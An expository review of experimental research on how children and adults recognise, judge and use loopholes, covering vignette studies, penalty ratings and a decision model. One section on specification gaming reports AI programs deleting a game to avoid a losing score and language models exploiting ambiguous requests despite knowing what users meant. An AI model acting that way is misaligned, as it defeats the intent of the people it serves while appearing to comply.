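# Experimental studies of how people judge loophole exploitation

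## What a loophole is and what experiments ask about it

A father tells his daughter that it is time to put the tablet down. She lays it on the table and keeps watching. On one reading of his words she has done as he asked, but she knows he meant something else. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this story to introduce a familiar behaviour that psychologists had hardly studied. Spirits in many folk tales twist the wishes they are asked to grant, and real workers and soldiers who dared not refuse an order have misunderstood it on purpose.

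People exploit a loophole when they follow a possible reading of an instruction or rule that they know defeats what its author wanted. Since 2014, psychologists and experimental legal scholars (who run surveys and experiments on how people understand law) have tested how children and adults recognise and judge loopholes, and when they expect them. Most of the experiments use stories about homes, roads and public places. Some researchers now also use this work to think about AI systems that follow instructions literally but disappoint the people who wrote them.

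### The parts of a loophole

To exploit a loophole, a person has to know their own goal, infer the other party's goal, see that the two conflict, and notice that the instruction is ambiguous. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) takes this list from research by Bridgers's group. For example, suppose a girl is watching something on a tablet and her father, who wants her to stop, says "Put it down." This can mean "stop using it" or "set it on a surface". She exploits the loophole if she knows he means the first but sets the tablet on a table and keeps watching.

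In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) propose that loophole exploitation requires some pressure to cooperate as well as conflict. Someone who could refuse without consequences would simply refuse. *Learning Loopholes*, a later paper on children, describes the same situation, in which the child does not want to obey but cannot risk disobeying.

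The unintended reading can come from almost any part of a sentence. Parents told Bridgers and her co-authors about a child who read one sentence when asked to do "some reading", and another who was told to stop jumping on "that couch" and moved to the other couch. Grammar can also create an unintended reading. Choi and colleagues use a tax rule of roughly this form: anyone who lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity pays 30 per cent, and everyone else pays 10. A client who lives elsewhere, is single, and has donated owes 30 per cent if the conditions are grouped as "(lives in Texas and is married) or has donated", but 10 per cent if they are grouped as "lives in Texas and (is married or has donated)". An adviser might honestly prefer either grouping, so to detect dishonest interpretations, Choi and colleagues also swapped the two rates and checked whether the interpretation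 changed with them.

If any of these parts is missing, the act is not a loophole. If the girl switches the tablet off, she has complied. If she keeps it in her hands and carries on using it, she is openly defying her father, which the papers call non-compliance.

Honest misunderstanding is harder to separate, because it can look like a loophole to an observer. The girl may have thought her father was afraid she would drop the tablet. In the survey by Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, some parents said their children first used loopholes at age two, but the researchers suspected that those children had just failed to understand. One way to tell the two apart is to ask separately what the speaker meant. Choi and colleagues did this with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They asked how many of its gold rings a model would give a user who requested "some", and in another version, they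 asked whether the user wanted one or more than one.

An unexpected solution is not always a loophole. In a story from Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, a mother says that she does not want to see anything on the floor, and her child heaps the toys on the bed, which follows her words but does not tidy the room. Suppose the child had instead packed up the toys she had outgrown for a younger cousin. Her mother would not have expected this, but it would give her the tidy room she wanted without sacrificing anything else she cared about.

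Some real behaviour is hard to classify as a loophole. *Flirting with resistance*, an interview study of how children resist their parents, describes a 13-year-old boy who did not want to vacuum the living room, so he vacuumed only the parts with the most visible tracks. The researchers call this minimal compliance and describe it as following the letter of the request but not its spirit. It is a loophole if "vacuum the living room" can mean "vacuum some of the living room"; otherwise he only did half the job, as a strict parent would say.

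### Wording and purpose

The letter of a rule is its literal wording, and its spirit is the purpose its author wanted it to achieve. An act can follow or violate each, which gives four combinations. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, illustrate all four with John, who wants a clean apartment and hangs a "no shoes allowed in the house" sign on his door.

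| | Purpose respected | Purpose defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Wording kept | A guest comes in barefoot with clean feet | A guest walks barefoot through mud and comes in |
| Wording broken | A guest tries on brand-new shoes indoors | A guest comes in wearing dirty boots |

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer named the two mixed cells. The muddy feet are a case of underinclusion, because the wording doesn't cover something the rule was meant to prevent. The new shoes are a case of overinclusion, because the wording forbids something harmless.

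Loopholes occur only in the cell where someone follows the wording but defeats the purpose, though not every case in that cell is a loophole. The muddy guest may not know why John put up the sign, in which case she has defeated his purpose without exploiting anything. Her case also differs from the tablet case because "No shoes" is not ambiguous. It has a gap, since it doesn't cover other ways of bringing in mud.

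Rule-makers sometimes leave loopholes for good reasons. In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) describe a university whose parking law reserves spaces for cars with a disabled plate. A driver without a disability who borrows such a car can lawfully park there, taking a space meant for someone with a disability. The law could have made the driver's health the condition for parking, but an officer can check a plate much more easily than a driver's health.

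The table works less well for spoken requests. Most people who hear "put the tablet down" in that living room would take it to mean "stop", and someone who treats that ordinary meaning as the wording will say that the girl violated it. She belongs in the loophole cell only if following any possible reading of the words counts as following the wording.

### Five questions a study can ask

Suppose a researcher shows people the tablet story and wants their verdict. There are at least five things to ask.

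- Did she break the rule? Struchiner and colleagues put this to their participants almost word for word.
- Was the act wrong? Struchiner and colleagues asked in some of their studies whether the character was morally blameworthy, and Garcia and colleagues asked whether the driver should get a ticket.
- How much trouble will follow? Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman asked this about children and their parents. The answer is an expected penalty, a prediction about what someone else will do.
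- What did the author want? Garcia and colleagues asked whether driving at a given speed violated the intention of the speeding law.
- Would the author approve? None of these studies asked this outright. The nearest is a question in Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman about how upset the parent would be.

People can answer these questions differently about the same act without contradicting themselves. For example, Garcia and colleagues gave respondents a story about a driver doing 57 miles an hour on a road with a limit of 55. Three quarters of the respondents called the driving illegal, and none thought it deserved a ticket.

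The expected penalty can differ from both verdicts. The girl may expect little trouble because her father will laugh, or because she has plausible deniability, meaning she can credibly claim that she misunderstood. Neither is a reason to think that she behaved well. A bad-tempered parent may also punish an honest mistake, so a respondent can predict a lot of trouble for a child who did nothing wrong.

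Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, point out that people weigh what a person intended or believed against what happened, and that the balance differs between judgements of wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character. Even the question "was it wrong?" is therefore too imprecise, and researchers who ask about punishment have not measured blame.

A rule's author may object to an act that doesn't defeat the rule's purpose, or approve of one that does. John put up his sign because he wants clean floors, and brand-new shoes would not dirty them. He may still object to a guest who wears them inside, because he does not want to inspect soles at the door or argue about the next exception. Struchiner and colleagues review the legal version of this argument, which is that applying a rule by its text is quicker, cheaper and more predictable than working out the best result in each case.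 So an author may want people to follow the wording even where the purpose is not at stake. The father, in contrast, wanted his daughter to stop watching, but may be so taken with her trick that he lets her finish the episode.

Studies also differ in how respondents learn what the rule's author wanted. Struchiner and colleagues told participants the purpose of the rule. Garcia and colleagues did so in their parking stories but left people to infer it in stories about taxes and fishing. Garcia and colleagues define the spirit of a law as its *perceived* intention, because ordinary people often do not know the real one and lawmakers may forget it. They expect people to agree broadly about why the law forbids murder, but to divide by party over the purpose of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010.

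### Specification gaming and the designer's approval

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally specified without bringing about the intended outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student copying someone else's homework to get the reward for doing well. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman mention programs that learned to delete a game to avoid the negative score for losing it. The fault may lie in the score itself or, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds, in a bug or omission in the environment where the system learns. Specification gaming is a wider category than loophole exploitation, because a system can game its objective without representing anyone's purpose. However, Choi and colleagues found language models that exploited an ambiguous request although they could correctly report what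 the user meant, so the 2021 claim by Bridgers and her co-authors that machines no more misunderstand on purpose than a falling bridge is lazy is now too simple. Whether or not a system represents the purpose, calling its behaviour an exploit depends on what the designer wanted, and the obvious test is to describe the behaviour to the designer and ask. A strange strategy is a welcome surprise if it has designer endorsement, meaning the designer approves of it on reflection, and an exploit if it does not.

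There are several reasons to ask people other than the designer. The designer may be unreachable, or may be a team whose members disagree. The designer may never have thought about the case, or may have forgotten, as Garcia and colleagues say of lawmakers. A company that built a system also has an interest in calling the system's behaviour acceptable. And the designer did not always write the instruction that went wrong. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) concerns models that exploit flaws in a task specification when they are in use after training, and a customer may well have written that specification. A survey could reach lay respondents (people with no special training and no part in writing the rule) or stakeholders (people the system affects). It would be cheap and repeatable. But its organisers would still have to choose a question, and respondents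 would be predicting the designer's answer only if that question were "would the designer approve?"

### How a vignette experiment works

Nearly all the evidence comes from vignettes, brief stories that participants read and judge. The researcher writes several versions of a story that differ in one detail, randomly assigns participants to versions, and compares their answers. If the versions are otherwise identical, any difference in the answers beyond chance is due to that detail.

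Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman wrote nine stories based on examples from parents. Each story had three endings, in which the child complies, defies the parent or finds a loophole, making 27 scenarios in total. Each of 55 adults read nine scenarios, three with each kind of ending, and the researchers rotated the endings so that every story appeared with all three. They needed the rotation because some stories are more serious than others. Going outside alone is more dangerous than finishing the popcorn, so if only the popcorn story had a loophole ending, researchers could mistake the mildness of that story for leniency towards loopholes.

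Participants then chose from four answers, running from "no trouble" to "a lot of trouble", which the researchers coded as 0 to 3. A one-point gap between two endings is one step on that scale, such as from "a little bit of trouble" to "trouble". Averaging assumes that all the steps are the same size, which they may not be. Some studies use a seven-point scale, and others ask for only yes or no and report percentages. For yes-or-no answers, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of a "yes" are the number who say yes divided by the number who say no, and an odds ratio of 2 means that these odds are twice as high in one condition as in the other. Many of the papers use mixed-effects regression, a statistical method that accounts for some people rating everything harshly and some stories drawing harsh ratings from everyone.

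Participants do not have to see every version of a story. Garcia and colleagues gave each of 81 adults one speeding story, with the driver going either 57 or 87 miles an hour, so that nobody could compare the two and guess the purpose of the study. They also checked that people remembered the speed, and hid an instruction in a long preamble to catch anyone who was not reading. The method needs more adapting for young children. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman had an artist illustrate the stories, replaced the written scale with coloured faces, and let the children practise with the faces first.

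The stories in that study described the child's action but not the child's thoughts, and the researchers did not ask participants what they supposed the child was thinking. They concede that some of the children they tested may have thought the character was honestly confused. Any child who did was rating a mistake, but that rating still counted toward the average for loopholes.

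## How adults recognise loopholes and why they expect a lighter penalty

Adults have little difficulty recognising a loophole once it has been defined for them. In their 2021 survey, Bridgers and colleagues gave parents a definition and some examples, then asked them to classify the behaviour in two short stories. Of these parents, 93 per cent correctly identified the loophole and 91 per cent the defiance. The test was easy because the parents had just read the definition, so it does not show that they would have distinguished the two acts without help.

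The experiments test recognition less directly. In the 2021 experiment with adults, participants learned only that they would read about children responding in some way to a parent's request. If participants expect different consequences for a loophole than for defiance, they must see some difference between the two, even if they have no name for it.

### Who exploits loopholes, and when

Bridgers and colleagues open their 2025 paper in *Cognition* with a story from the Russian revolution of 1917. Officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block several thousand marching mill-workers. The riders lined up their horses as a barrier, then sat still while the workers ducked under them and marched on. The soldiers knew what their officers wanted, did not want to do it, and could not safely refuse.

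The three studies in the 2025 paper extend the subject from parents and children to social life in general. In the first, the researchers found that loopholes are widespread and that people exploit them most often when dealing with an equal or with someone who has power over them. This fits the idea that loopholes are a substitute for refusing. A manager can refuse a junior employee's request, but the junior employee usually can't refuse the manager's, and a housemate who refuses may have to live with the resentment. Bridgers told Scientific American, in *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*, that "it might feel risky to outright refuse" even when one doesn't want to cooperate.

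Part of this pattern may arise because people with power receive fewer instructions from those below them, so they have fewer chances to misunderstand one on purpose. A count of loopholes in each kind of relationship does not separate people's opportunities to use them from their willingness to do so.

In the second study, people reliably distinguished loopholes from both compliance and defiance. In the third, people predicted that others would be most likely to exploit a loophole when both the listener's goal conflicted with the speaker's and defiance would have bad consequences.

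These are the same two conditions that the group proposed in 2021, and participants seem to have understood them without being taught the theory. However, they were predicting what other people would do, and their shared intuitions could be wrong about how often people actually use loopholes.

### How much lighter the penalty is

The 55 adults in the 2021 experiment rated how much trouble the child in each story would get into, how upset the parent would be, and how funny the parent would find it. They chose options from a menu to complete sentences, such as one about how upset Avni's mother feels about Avni heaping her toys on the bed. As Bridgers and colleagues had predicted, the adults expected loopholes to bring less trouble than defiance.

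Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, repeated the comparison with stories about adults. In one, Omar is bouncing a basketball in the kitchen, and his housemate says "no bouncing balls in the kitchen". The story ends with Omar going outside, carrying on, or moving to the living room and bouncing the ball there. A group of 180 adults read twelve everyday stories, four with each ending. The speaker and listener were equals in half of the stories, and the speaker had more power in the other half. Another 180 people read stories involving moral wrongs, and there the lighter penalty for loopholes disappeared.

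The table gives the average differences for the everyday stories. The two columns use different scales, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

| Rating of a loophole | Bridgers and colleagues, 2021 (scale 0 to 3) | Parece and colleagues, everyday stories (scale 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble, compared with defiance | 0.65 lower | 1.14 lower |
| Upset, compared with defiance | 0.68 lower | 1.28 lower |
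| Funniness, compared with defiance | 0.77 higher | 1.13 higher |
| Funniness, compared with compliance | 0.65 higher | 1.11 higher |

A difference of 0.65 on the first scale is about the same as two in three respondents answering one step lower and the rest not changing their answer. The difference is about seven times its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

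People expect less trouble for using a loophole than for open defiance, but still much more than for complying. Parece and colleagues found that loopholes scored 4.30 points higher than compliance on expected trouble and 1.14 points lower than defiance. People therefore expect a loophole to cause roughly 79 per cent of the extra trouble that defiance would cause compared with compliance. The figure for upset is almost the same.

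People usually expect defiance to bring more trouble than a loophole, even though the average difference in their ratings is modest. In a second experiment with 150 new participants, Parece and colleagues showed the two responses side by side and asked which would get the listener into more trouble. Their regression implies that people picked defiance about 85 per cent of the time for the everyday stories. The small average gap in ratings could have come from a minority who were very lenient towards loopholes, with everyone else seeing no difference. The side-by-side choices make that unlikely, although people forced to choose will also reveal differences they consider tiny.

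The reduction in expected penalty looks larger in the 2021 experiment, at 22 per cent of the scale, than in the later one, at 11 per cent. Perhaps people expect parents to be more indulgent than housemates and bosses, but the scales had different labels and numbers of steps, so the comparison can't show whether that is the reason. Both experiments used American adults recruited online, and neither can show whether people elsewhere expect the same leniency. *Learning Loopholes* reports that American children aged four to ten also expected loopholes to bring less trouble than defiance.

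### A model of the choice

A 2021 workshop paper by Bridgers and colleagues sketched the research group's first account of when a loophole is worth using, if it is penalised less than defiance but more than compliance. The paper starts from the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of mathematical models of conversation in which a listener considers what a speaker might mean and works out which meaning would have led a sensible speaker to choose those words. Normally the listener then plans an action that serves the speaker's goal.

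The sketch adds a step for cases where the planned action would turn out badly for the listener. The listener begins what the paper calls a "loophole search", going back to the other possible meanings and giving more weight to the useful ones. The listener then supposes that one of these was the intended meaning and acts on it. The girl works out that "put it down" means "stop", doesn't want to stop, and goes back to the meaning "set it on a surface".

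This describes how someone might find a loophole. It says little about why they would bother, when they could ignore the request and save themselves the search. Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Ambivalence by design*, supply the missing part, which is a social penalty for appearing uncooperative. Their listener makes the decision in roughly these steps:

1. The listener considers the available acts and how much each would benefit them.
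2. The listener considers how much each act would benefit the speaker, and gives that some weight too.
3. For each act, the listener imagines a naive observer who sees it and tries to infer whether the person meant to cooperate.
4. The more strongly the observer would infer bad intent, the larger the penalty the listener expects.
5. The listener compares the totals and favours the act with the highest one.

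The observer is naive because they do not consider that someone might misunderstand on purpose. They assume that a person who does the wrong thing has either misread the request or does not care about it.

A simplified equation, which leaves out much of the detail in the model, captures the trade-off:

value of an act = own gain + regard for the speaker − k × P(bad intent, given the act)

Here P is the probability the observer assigns to bad intent, and k is the penalty if the observer is certain of it. The numbers in this example are invented. The girl gains 10 if she keeps watching and 0 if she stops. She cares somewhat about what her father wants, which adds 3 if she complies. The penalty k is 12. P is 0 if she switches the tablet off, 0.4 if she sets it on the table and keeps watching, and 1 if she keeps holding it and watching.

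| Act | Own gain | Regard for father | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 3 | 12 × 0 = 0 | 3 |
| Loophole | 10 | 0 | 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Defy | 10 | 0 | 12 × 1 = 12 | −2 |

She uses the loophole. If the observer's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9, perhaps because her father has made himself clearer, the penalty for the loophole becomes 10.8 and the loophole's total falls to −0.8, so she complies. She switches to complying when the probability reaches 7/12, or about 0.58.

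The same numbers reproduce the pattern in the third study of the 2025 paper. If she is bored with her film and gains 0 from watching it, the conflict disappears. Complying still scores 3, while the loophole drops to −4.8. If the film has its original value but k falls from 12 to 1, most of the penalty for defiance is gone. The loophole then scores 9.6, only slightly more than defiance at 9, so if thinking up a loophole takes even a little effort (lowering its score by 1, say), she will defy him. If k instead rises above 17.5, the loophole also becomes too risky, and she complies.

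This simplified version implies that a listener with a free loophole available should never defy anyone, because the loophole scores better than defiance as long as the observer has any doubt at all. Yet people do defy others. Some don't think of a loophole in time, and others want the speaker to know that they are refusing, a motive the equation has no term for. A striker, for example, would defeat the point of the strike by pretending to have misunderstood the shift rota.

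### Where the observer's probability comes from

The explanation depends on the gap between 0.4 and 1, and a number like 0.4 could arise as follows. Suppose the observer thinks the girl is equally likely to be cooperative or not to care what her father wants. A cooperative girl switches the tablet off 70 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent, she honestly takes "put it down" to be about where the tablet should go, and sets it on the table. An uncaring girl keeps it in her hands 80 per cent of the time and rests it on the table the other 20 per cent, because her arms are tired.

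The observer now sees the tablet on the table. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the girl doesn't care is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. If she had kept holding it, the observer would be certain that she didn't care, because a cooperative girl never does that.

The penalty is lighter because an honest person might have made the same mistake. If an honest girl would misread the request only about one time in 45, the probability of bad intent rises to 0.9. With the gains and penalty used above, using the loophole is better for her than complying only if an honest child would misread her father more than one time in seven. That rate seems high, since most children who have heard "put it down" many times know what it means.

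The ratings from Parece and colleagues give a rough idea of a realistic probability. If expected trouble is proportional to the observer's probability, and that probability is 0 for compliance and 1 for defiance, then a loophole rated 79 per cent of the way from compliance to defiance has a probability of about 0.79. With k at 12 and regard at 3, the girl would need to gain more than about 12.5 from the film to prefer the loophole to compliance. Above a gain of 15, she would prefer open defiance to compliance too. Between those two values, she would use a loophole if she had one and obey otherwise. With a probability of 0.4, that range would start at 7.8. A smaller discount therefore leaves fewer situations in which a loophole tempts someone who would otherwise have obeyed.

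This conversion is crude, because people's ratings of trouble may reflect more than suspicion of bad intent. If they do, the model attributes the whole reduction in trouble to doubt about the listener's intentions, when it has several sources.

### When nobody would believe the excuse

Plausible deniability was an established idea in the study of conversation before anyone applied it to loopholes. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, used it to explain why people hint at things instead of saying them. Their theory assumes that conversation mixes cooperation with conflict. When a request is indirect, a cooperative listener can accept it, but an uncooperative one has no good opening to retaliate. They support this idea with a game-theoretic model of the advantages and disadvantages of asking directly or indirectly.

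In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker describe a driver who wants to bribe a police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. An open offer would work on a corrupt officer but get the driver arrested by an honest one. A veiled offer, such as a remark about settling the matter here, may also work on a corrupt officer, and an honest one can let it pass. They argue that everyday situations have the same structure, except that the risk is embarrassment and anger instead of arrest, as when someone tries to bribe an honest maître d' for a table.

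Some linguists now also call it a loophole when speakers exploit the vagueness of their own words. According to *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* (2026), a speaker who stays vague can retract a meaning when challenged, which protects both their reputation and the relationship. *On the Role of Loopholes in Polite Communication* attributes this to words that people can reasonably apply in different ways. "Large" depends on the comparison and "beautiful" on who is judging, whereas there is much less to argue about with "alive".

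In the cases that Bridgers and her colleagues study, the positions are reversed. The father chose the vague words innocently, and his daughter benefits from them. If she can credibly claim that she misunderstood, he may hesitate to punish her. But Parece and colleagues doubt that people in their stories could make such a claim, and write that claims of this kind "don't pass the giggle test". In their opening example, a mother snaps "put some headphones on!" at a teenager who is playing loud music on the sofa. The teenager puts headphones on but leaves the music blaring into the room. The mother would not accept that this was a misunderstanding.

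The tablet story is based on a real incident that Ullman, the senior researcher in the group, described to BOLD. It involved his five-year-old son and a phone rather than a daughter and a tablet. "It's clear that he knew what I meant," Ullman said. If plausible deniability requires a parent who might be fooled, the son didn't have it either.

Parece and her colleagues also object that deniability may be a circular explanation for why the lighter penalty disappears in moral cases. The explanation is that deniability is available for everyday requests but not for moral ones. If the only reason given for this difference is that nobody could misunderstand a moral request, the explanation just restates that moral requests are special.

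One way to defend deniability against the first objection is to say that even a feeble excuse leaves a little doubt, which earns a little leniency. This fits the modest reduction in the penalty. Unless people expect no leniency for the teenager's trick, it fits that case less well, because there is no doubt at all.

The other defence is that deniability doesn't need to convince the person who gave the instruction. The honest police officer may be sure that the driver was offering a bribe and still lack the evidence to act on it. The Cossacks' officers presumably knew what the riders were doing, but to punish them they would have had to explain why it was wrong to form a blockade as ordered and hold it. On this view, the listener's protection depends on what a third party could conclude from the words and the act alone, which is close to what the naive observer infers in the model of Qian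 and colleagues. This defence works well for armies, courts and offices, where people who punish may have to justify themselves, but badly for a father alone with his daughter, because he needs no proof and, unlike the observer, is not naive about her.

Researchers could use the stories from these experiments to tell these possibilities apart, because some of the excuses are much more believable than others. Omar's housemate objected to bouncing balls in the kitchen, and an honest person might well conclude that she was worried about the glasses and wouldn't mind the living room. The teenager with the headphones has no believable excuse of this kind. If doubt about intentions drives the lighter penalty, participants should expect a loophole to bring Omar much less trouble than defiance would, but the teenager almost as much. One group of participants could rate how likely an honest listener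 would be to misread each request, and another could rate the expected trouble. The stories were not sorted by how believable the excuse was in either the 2021 experiment or the one by Parece and colleagues.

Even that test would need some care, because some loopholes give the speaker part of what she wanted. When Omar moves to the living room, the kitchen is free of basketballs, and when the child moves to the other couch, the jumping on the first one stops. People may expect less trouble for these acts because they do less damage to the speaker's goal, whatever anyone believes about the listener's intentions. In the equation, that effect belongs under regard for the speaker, not under the penalty. The tablet on the table and the headphones on the teenager's head are better test cases because the parent gets nothing from either.

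### Amusement as a second explanation

In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues proposed that amusement, as well as deniability, makes parents less likely to punish a loophole. They reasoned that people find violated expectations funny and may admire a clever trick. Some parents in their survey said that their children's loopholes made them laugh, and one put it down to "added brainpower". Some parents also felt they couldn't really punish a child for something that people do all the time.

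Unlike deniability, amusement can explain leniency when nobody believes the excuse. The amusement may even be stronger in those cases. The headphones are funny because the pretence is so obvious, and a real misunderstanding would only be puzzling. The two explanations therefore make opposite predictions about some cases. Making an excuse more believable should increase leniency if leniency depends on doubt, but may reduce it if people are lenient because they are amused.

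The ratings are consistent with amusement causing the leniency, but they don't establish that it does. In both experiments, people expected speakers to find loopholes funnier than defiance and expected loopholes to lead to less trouble. The same participants gave both ratings for the same story, and someone who has just said the mother would be amused may feel some pressure to say she wouldn't be very angry. The effect could also run the other way, since it is easier to find something funny when it isn't serious. In the moral stories, the amusement and the leniency disappeared together, which we would expect whether one causes the other or a serious wrong removes both.

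To separate the effect of humour from that of a believable excuse, a researcher would have to change how funny a loophole is while keeping the excuse equally believable. For example, a child told to do "some reading" could read one sentence silently and close the book, or could read it aloud in a theatrical voice and take a bow. Both responses follow the instruction literally, defeat its purpose, and leave the child with the same poor excuse. If people expect less trouble for the child who performs, amusement explains part of the lighter penalty. It would also help to vary who is watching, since a joke that a father enjoys at home may infuriate him in front of his own parents.

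Neither explanation includes the insult of an open refusal. A girl who says "no" is disputing her father's right to tell her what to do, whereas putting the tablet on the table at least looks like obedience and lets them both carry on as though his authority were intact. A loophole could therefore bring a lighter penalty even from a humourless father who sees through it completely, or a heavier one if he thinks she is mocking him. In the 2021 stories and the everyday stories of 2023, the expected penalty for a loophole was lighter on average, but it may have been heavier in some cases.

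### A forecast of someone else's anger

In all of these ratings, participants predicted how Avni's mother or Omar's housemate would react. They did not say whether they themselves thought Avni or Omar had done anything wrong. Asking for predictions is the right approach for a theory of why people use loopholes, because the girl on the sofa will decide what to do based on how she expects her father to respond, whether or not his response is fair.

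Asking people how much trouble they expect a loophole to cause doesn't establish whether they find it acceptable, since the expected penalty can be lighter or harsher than their moral judgement would suggest. A respondent may think that using a loophole against a housemate is sneakier than honestly refusing, yet predict that the housemate will let it go, which lowers the average for expected trouble. Inferring moral judgements from that average would require further evidence about how the two are related.

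The experiments also don't show that the predictions are correct. Bridgers and colleagues did not require the 55 adults to be parents, and they had no record of what real parents did to compare with the ratings. The closest evidence is the comments from parents who laughed, but those parents had chosen to share a story about their child, and a parent who had shouted at the child might have been less willing to do so.

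A later version of *Skirting the Sacred* adds an experiment in which 453 people judged how blameworthy, permissible and offensive loopholes and defiance were. A listener who uses a loophole and escapes punishment may still be judged badly. For example, a housemate who laughs at the basketball in the living room may also decide not to trust Omar with the spare key.

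## How children come to recognise, judge and use loopholes

Unlike the adults in those experiments, children are still learning how to follow requests and get round them. The ages at which they manage different tasks give some idea of what the skill consists of. *Learning Loopholes*, which Bridgers, Parece and colleagues published in *Child Development* in 2025, reports a survey of parents and three experiments with children. The children rated how much trouble a loophole would cause, predicted when another child would use one, or made up loopholes themselves.

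The paper reports 733 participants, which appears to include 425 children whom parents described in the survey. If so, 308 children took part in the experiments, of whom 108 gave ratings, 140 made predictions and 60 invented loopholes.

### What parents report

Bridgers and colleagues first published the parent survey in 2021. They recruited 260 American parents online and asked about each of their children aged 3 to 18. Parents said whether the child used loopholes now, had done so in the past, or never had. If the child had used them, the parents also estimated how often, and at what ages the child had started, used them most and stopped.

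According to their parents, 45 per cent of the children currently used loopholes, 15 per cent had stopped and 40 per cent had never started. Children who used them did so between every few days and every few weeks. On average, children started at 5.6 years old, used loopholes most at 7.4 and stopped at 9.3, though reported stopping ages ranged from 3 to 17.

The average stopping age is probably too low. The researchers' graph of these ages covers only the 62 children who had already stopped, while 191 others were still using loopholes. The average therefore includes a 14-year-old who stopped at eight but not one who still uses loopholes and may stop later. The 40 per cent figure is also too high as an estimate of how many children will never use a loophole, because it includes very young children who may start later.

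Bridgers and colleagues suggest that loophole use declines because older children can't easily pretend to have misunderstood, and because their parents have seen the trick before and no longer find it funny. Both reasons apply mainly to loopholes used on parents, so teenagers may still use them on teachers and friends, where the parents answering the survey wouldn't see them.

Some parents had to remember what a child did ten years earlier. They also had to judge whether the child had understood the request. A parent may mistake a toddler's honest misunderstanding for a loophole. The survey also undercounts the most successful loopholes, because a parent who believes a child's false excuse won't report one.

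### How much trouble children expect

In the 2021 pilot experiment, 20 children from the United States and Britain each heard three illustrated stories over Zoom, one about compliance, one about defiance and one about a loophole. The researchers split the children by age into two groups of ten. On the scale from 0 to 3, the younger group (just over 4 to just over 6 years old) expected 0.61 points less trouble for loopholes than for defiance, and the older group (up to 10) expected 1.16 points less. With so few children, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

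*Learning Loopholes* seems to contradict the pilot's result for its younger group, but both results may be correct. According to Scientific American, the four-year-olds in the larger rating study expected a loophole to bring as much trouble as defiance, and only children aged five and over expected it to bring less. The pilot's younger group included five-year-olds, and in a group of ten, a few of them could have produced the whole difference.

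Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, give more detail about what appear to be the same 108 children, aged four to nine. The children took part online without a researcher present, and each judged six stories, two with each ending. On average, they rated loopholes 0.39 points below defiance and 1.82 points above compliance, so they expected a loophole to cause about 82 per cent of the extra trouble that defiance would cause compared with compliance. The equivalent figure for adults judging everyday requests between adults was 79 per cent, so children appear to expect a loophole to reduce trouble about as little as adults do.

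However, Murthy and colleagues found no reliable effect of age on the ratings overall or on the gap between loopholes and defiance. If only the older children see a difference between the two, the gap should be wider among them. Perhaps the gap appears at about five and then stays the same, which a test for steady change with age could miss. Or there may have been too few four-year-olds to detect a small gap among them. The evidence that children of five and over expect a lighter penalty for loopholes is therefore stronger than the evidence that four-year-olds don't.

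A lower trouble rating doesn't prove that a child has noticed the ambiguity in a request. In one story, a mother tells Sierra not to eat all the popcorn because dinner is soon, and Sierra eats all but three pieces. A child who thinks only about how much Sierra ate might expect her to get into slightly less trouble than if she had finished the bowl.

Children's explanations are better evidence of recognition. In the pilot, children who explained why a character would get in trouble for defying a parent said that the character hadn't listened. Older children explaining a loophole pointed out that the mother meant something different from what she said, or said that the character was trying to trick the parent. One nine-year-old heard about a boy who was told to stop playing on his Xbox and picked up a PlayStation. The child saw two possible explanations, and expected the boy to get in no trouble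 if he was confused and a little if he was doing it on purpose.

Eight of the 20 children in the pilot smiled or laughed at the loophole story, compared with one at the story of compliance and one at the story of defiance. BOLD reports that children in the larger study also found loopholes funnier than compliance or defiance. Ullman told the magazine that the reason remains "a big mystery", but suggested that loopholes are like puns because they combine two incompatible things, cooperating and not cooperating.

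Children presumably base these predictions on what happens in their own homes. The children in *Learning Loopholes* were American and mostly White, and the stories were about snacks, baths, screens and tidying up. If a family considers cheek worse than refusal, a six-year-old might reasonably expect to get into more trouble for using a loophole than for saying no. Parents who sign their children up for online experiments may also be unusually tolerant of clever answers.

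### Predicting and inventing loopholes

The prediction study in *Learning Loopholes* tested whether children understand why people use loopholes. Children aged five to ten predicted that a child would be more likely to use one when the child and the parent wanted different things. In one of the group's stories, for example, a father tells Bo that it is time to get in the tub, and Bo climbs into the empty bath and keeps playing with his Lego. Bo would have had no reason to do this if he had wanted a bath.

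Adults also expect more loopholes when open defiance would have bad consequences. A child could predict more loopholes during a conflict without understanding that these consequences matter, perhaps by expecting more mischief of every kind.

In the invention task described by Murthy and colleagues, a researcher told 60 children aged five to nine that a child in a story wanted to be a little tricky and sneaky but didn't know how. The researcher went through three examples, explaining how the character in each had technically done what the parent said but not what the parent intended. The children then had to help the characters in six new stories. The researchers classified the children's answers as loopholes, compliance, defiance, unclear or other.

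The children gave 357 answers, of which 159 (45 per cent) were loopholes. Each child produced an average of 2.65 loopholes out of a possible six. Five-year-olds suggested defiance more often than loopholes, while eight- and nine-year-olds suggested loopholes more often than any other kind of answer. Scientific American reports that children could reliably invent loopholes by the age of eight.

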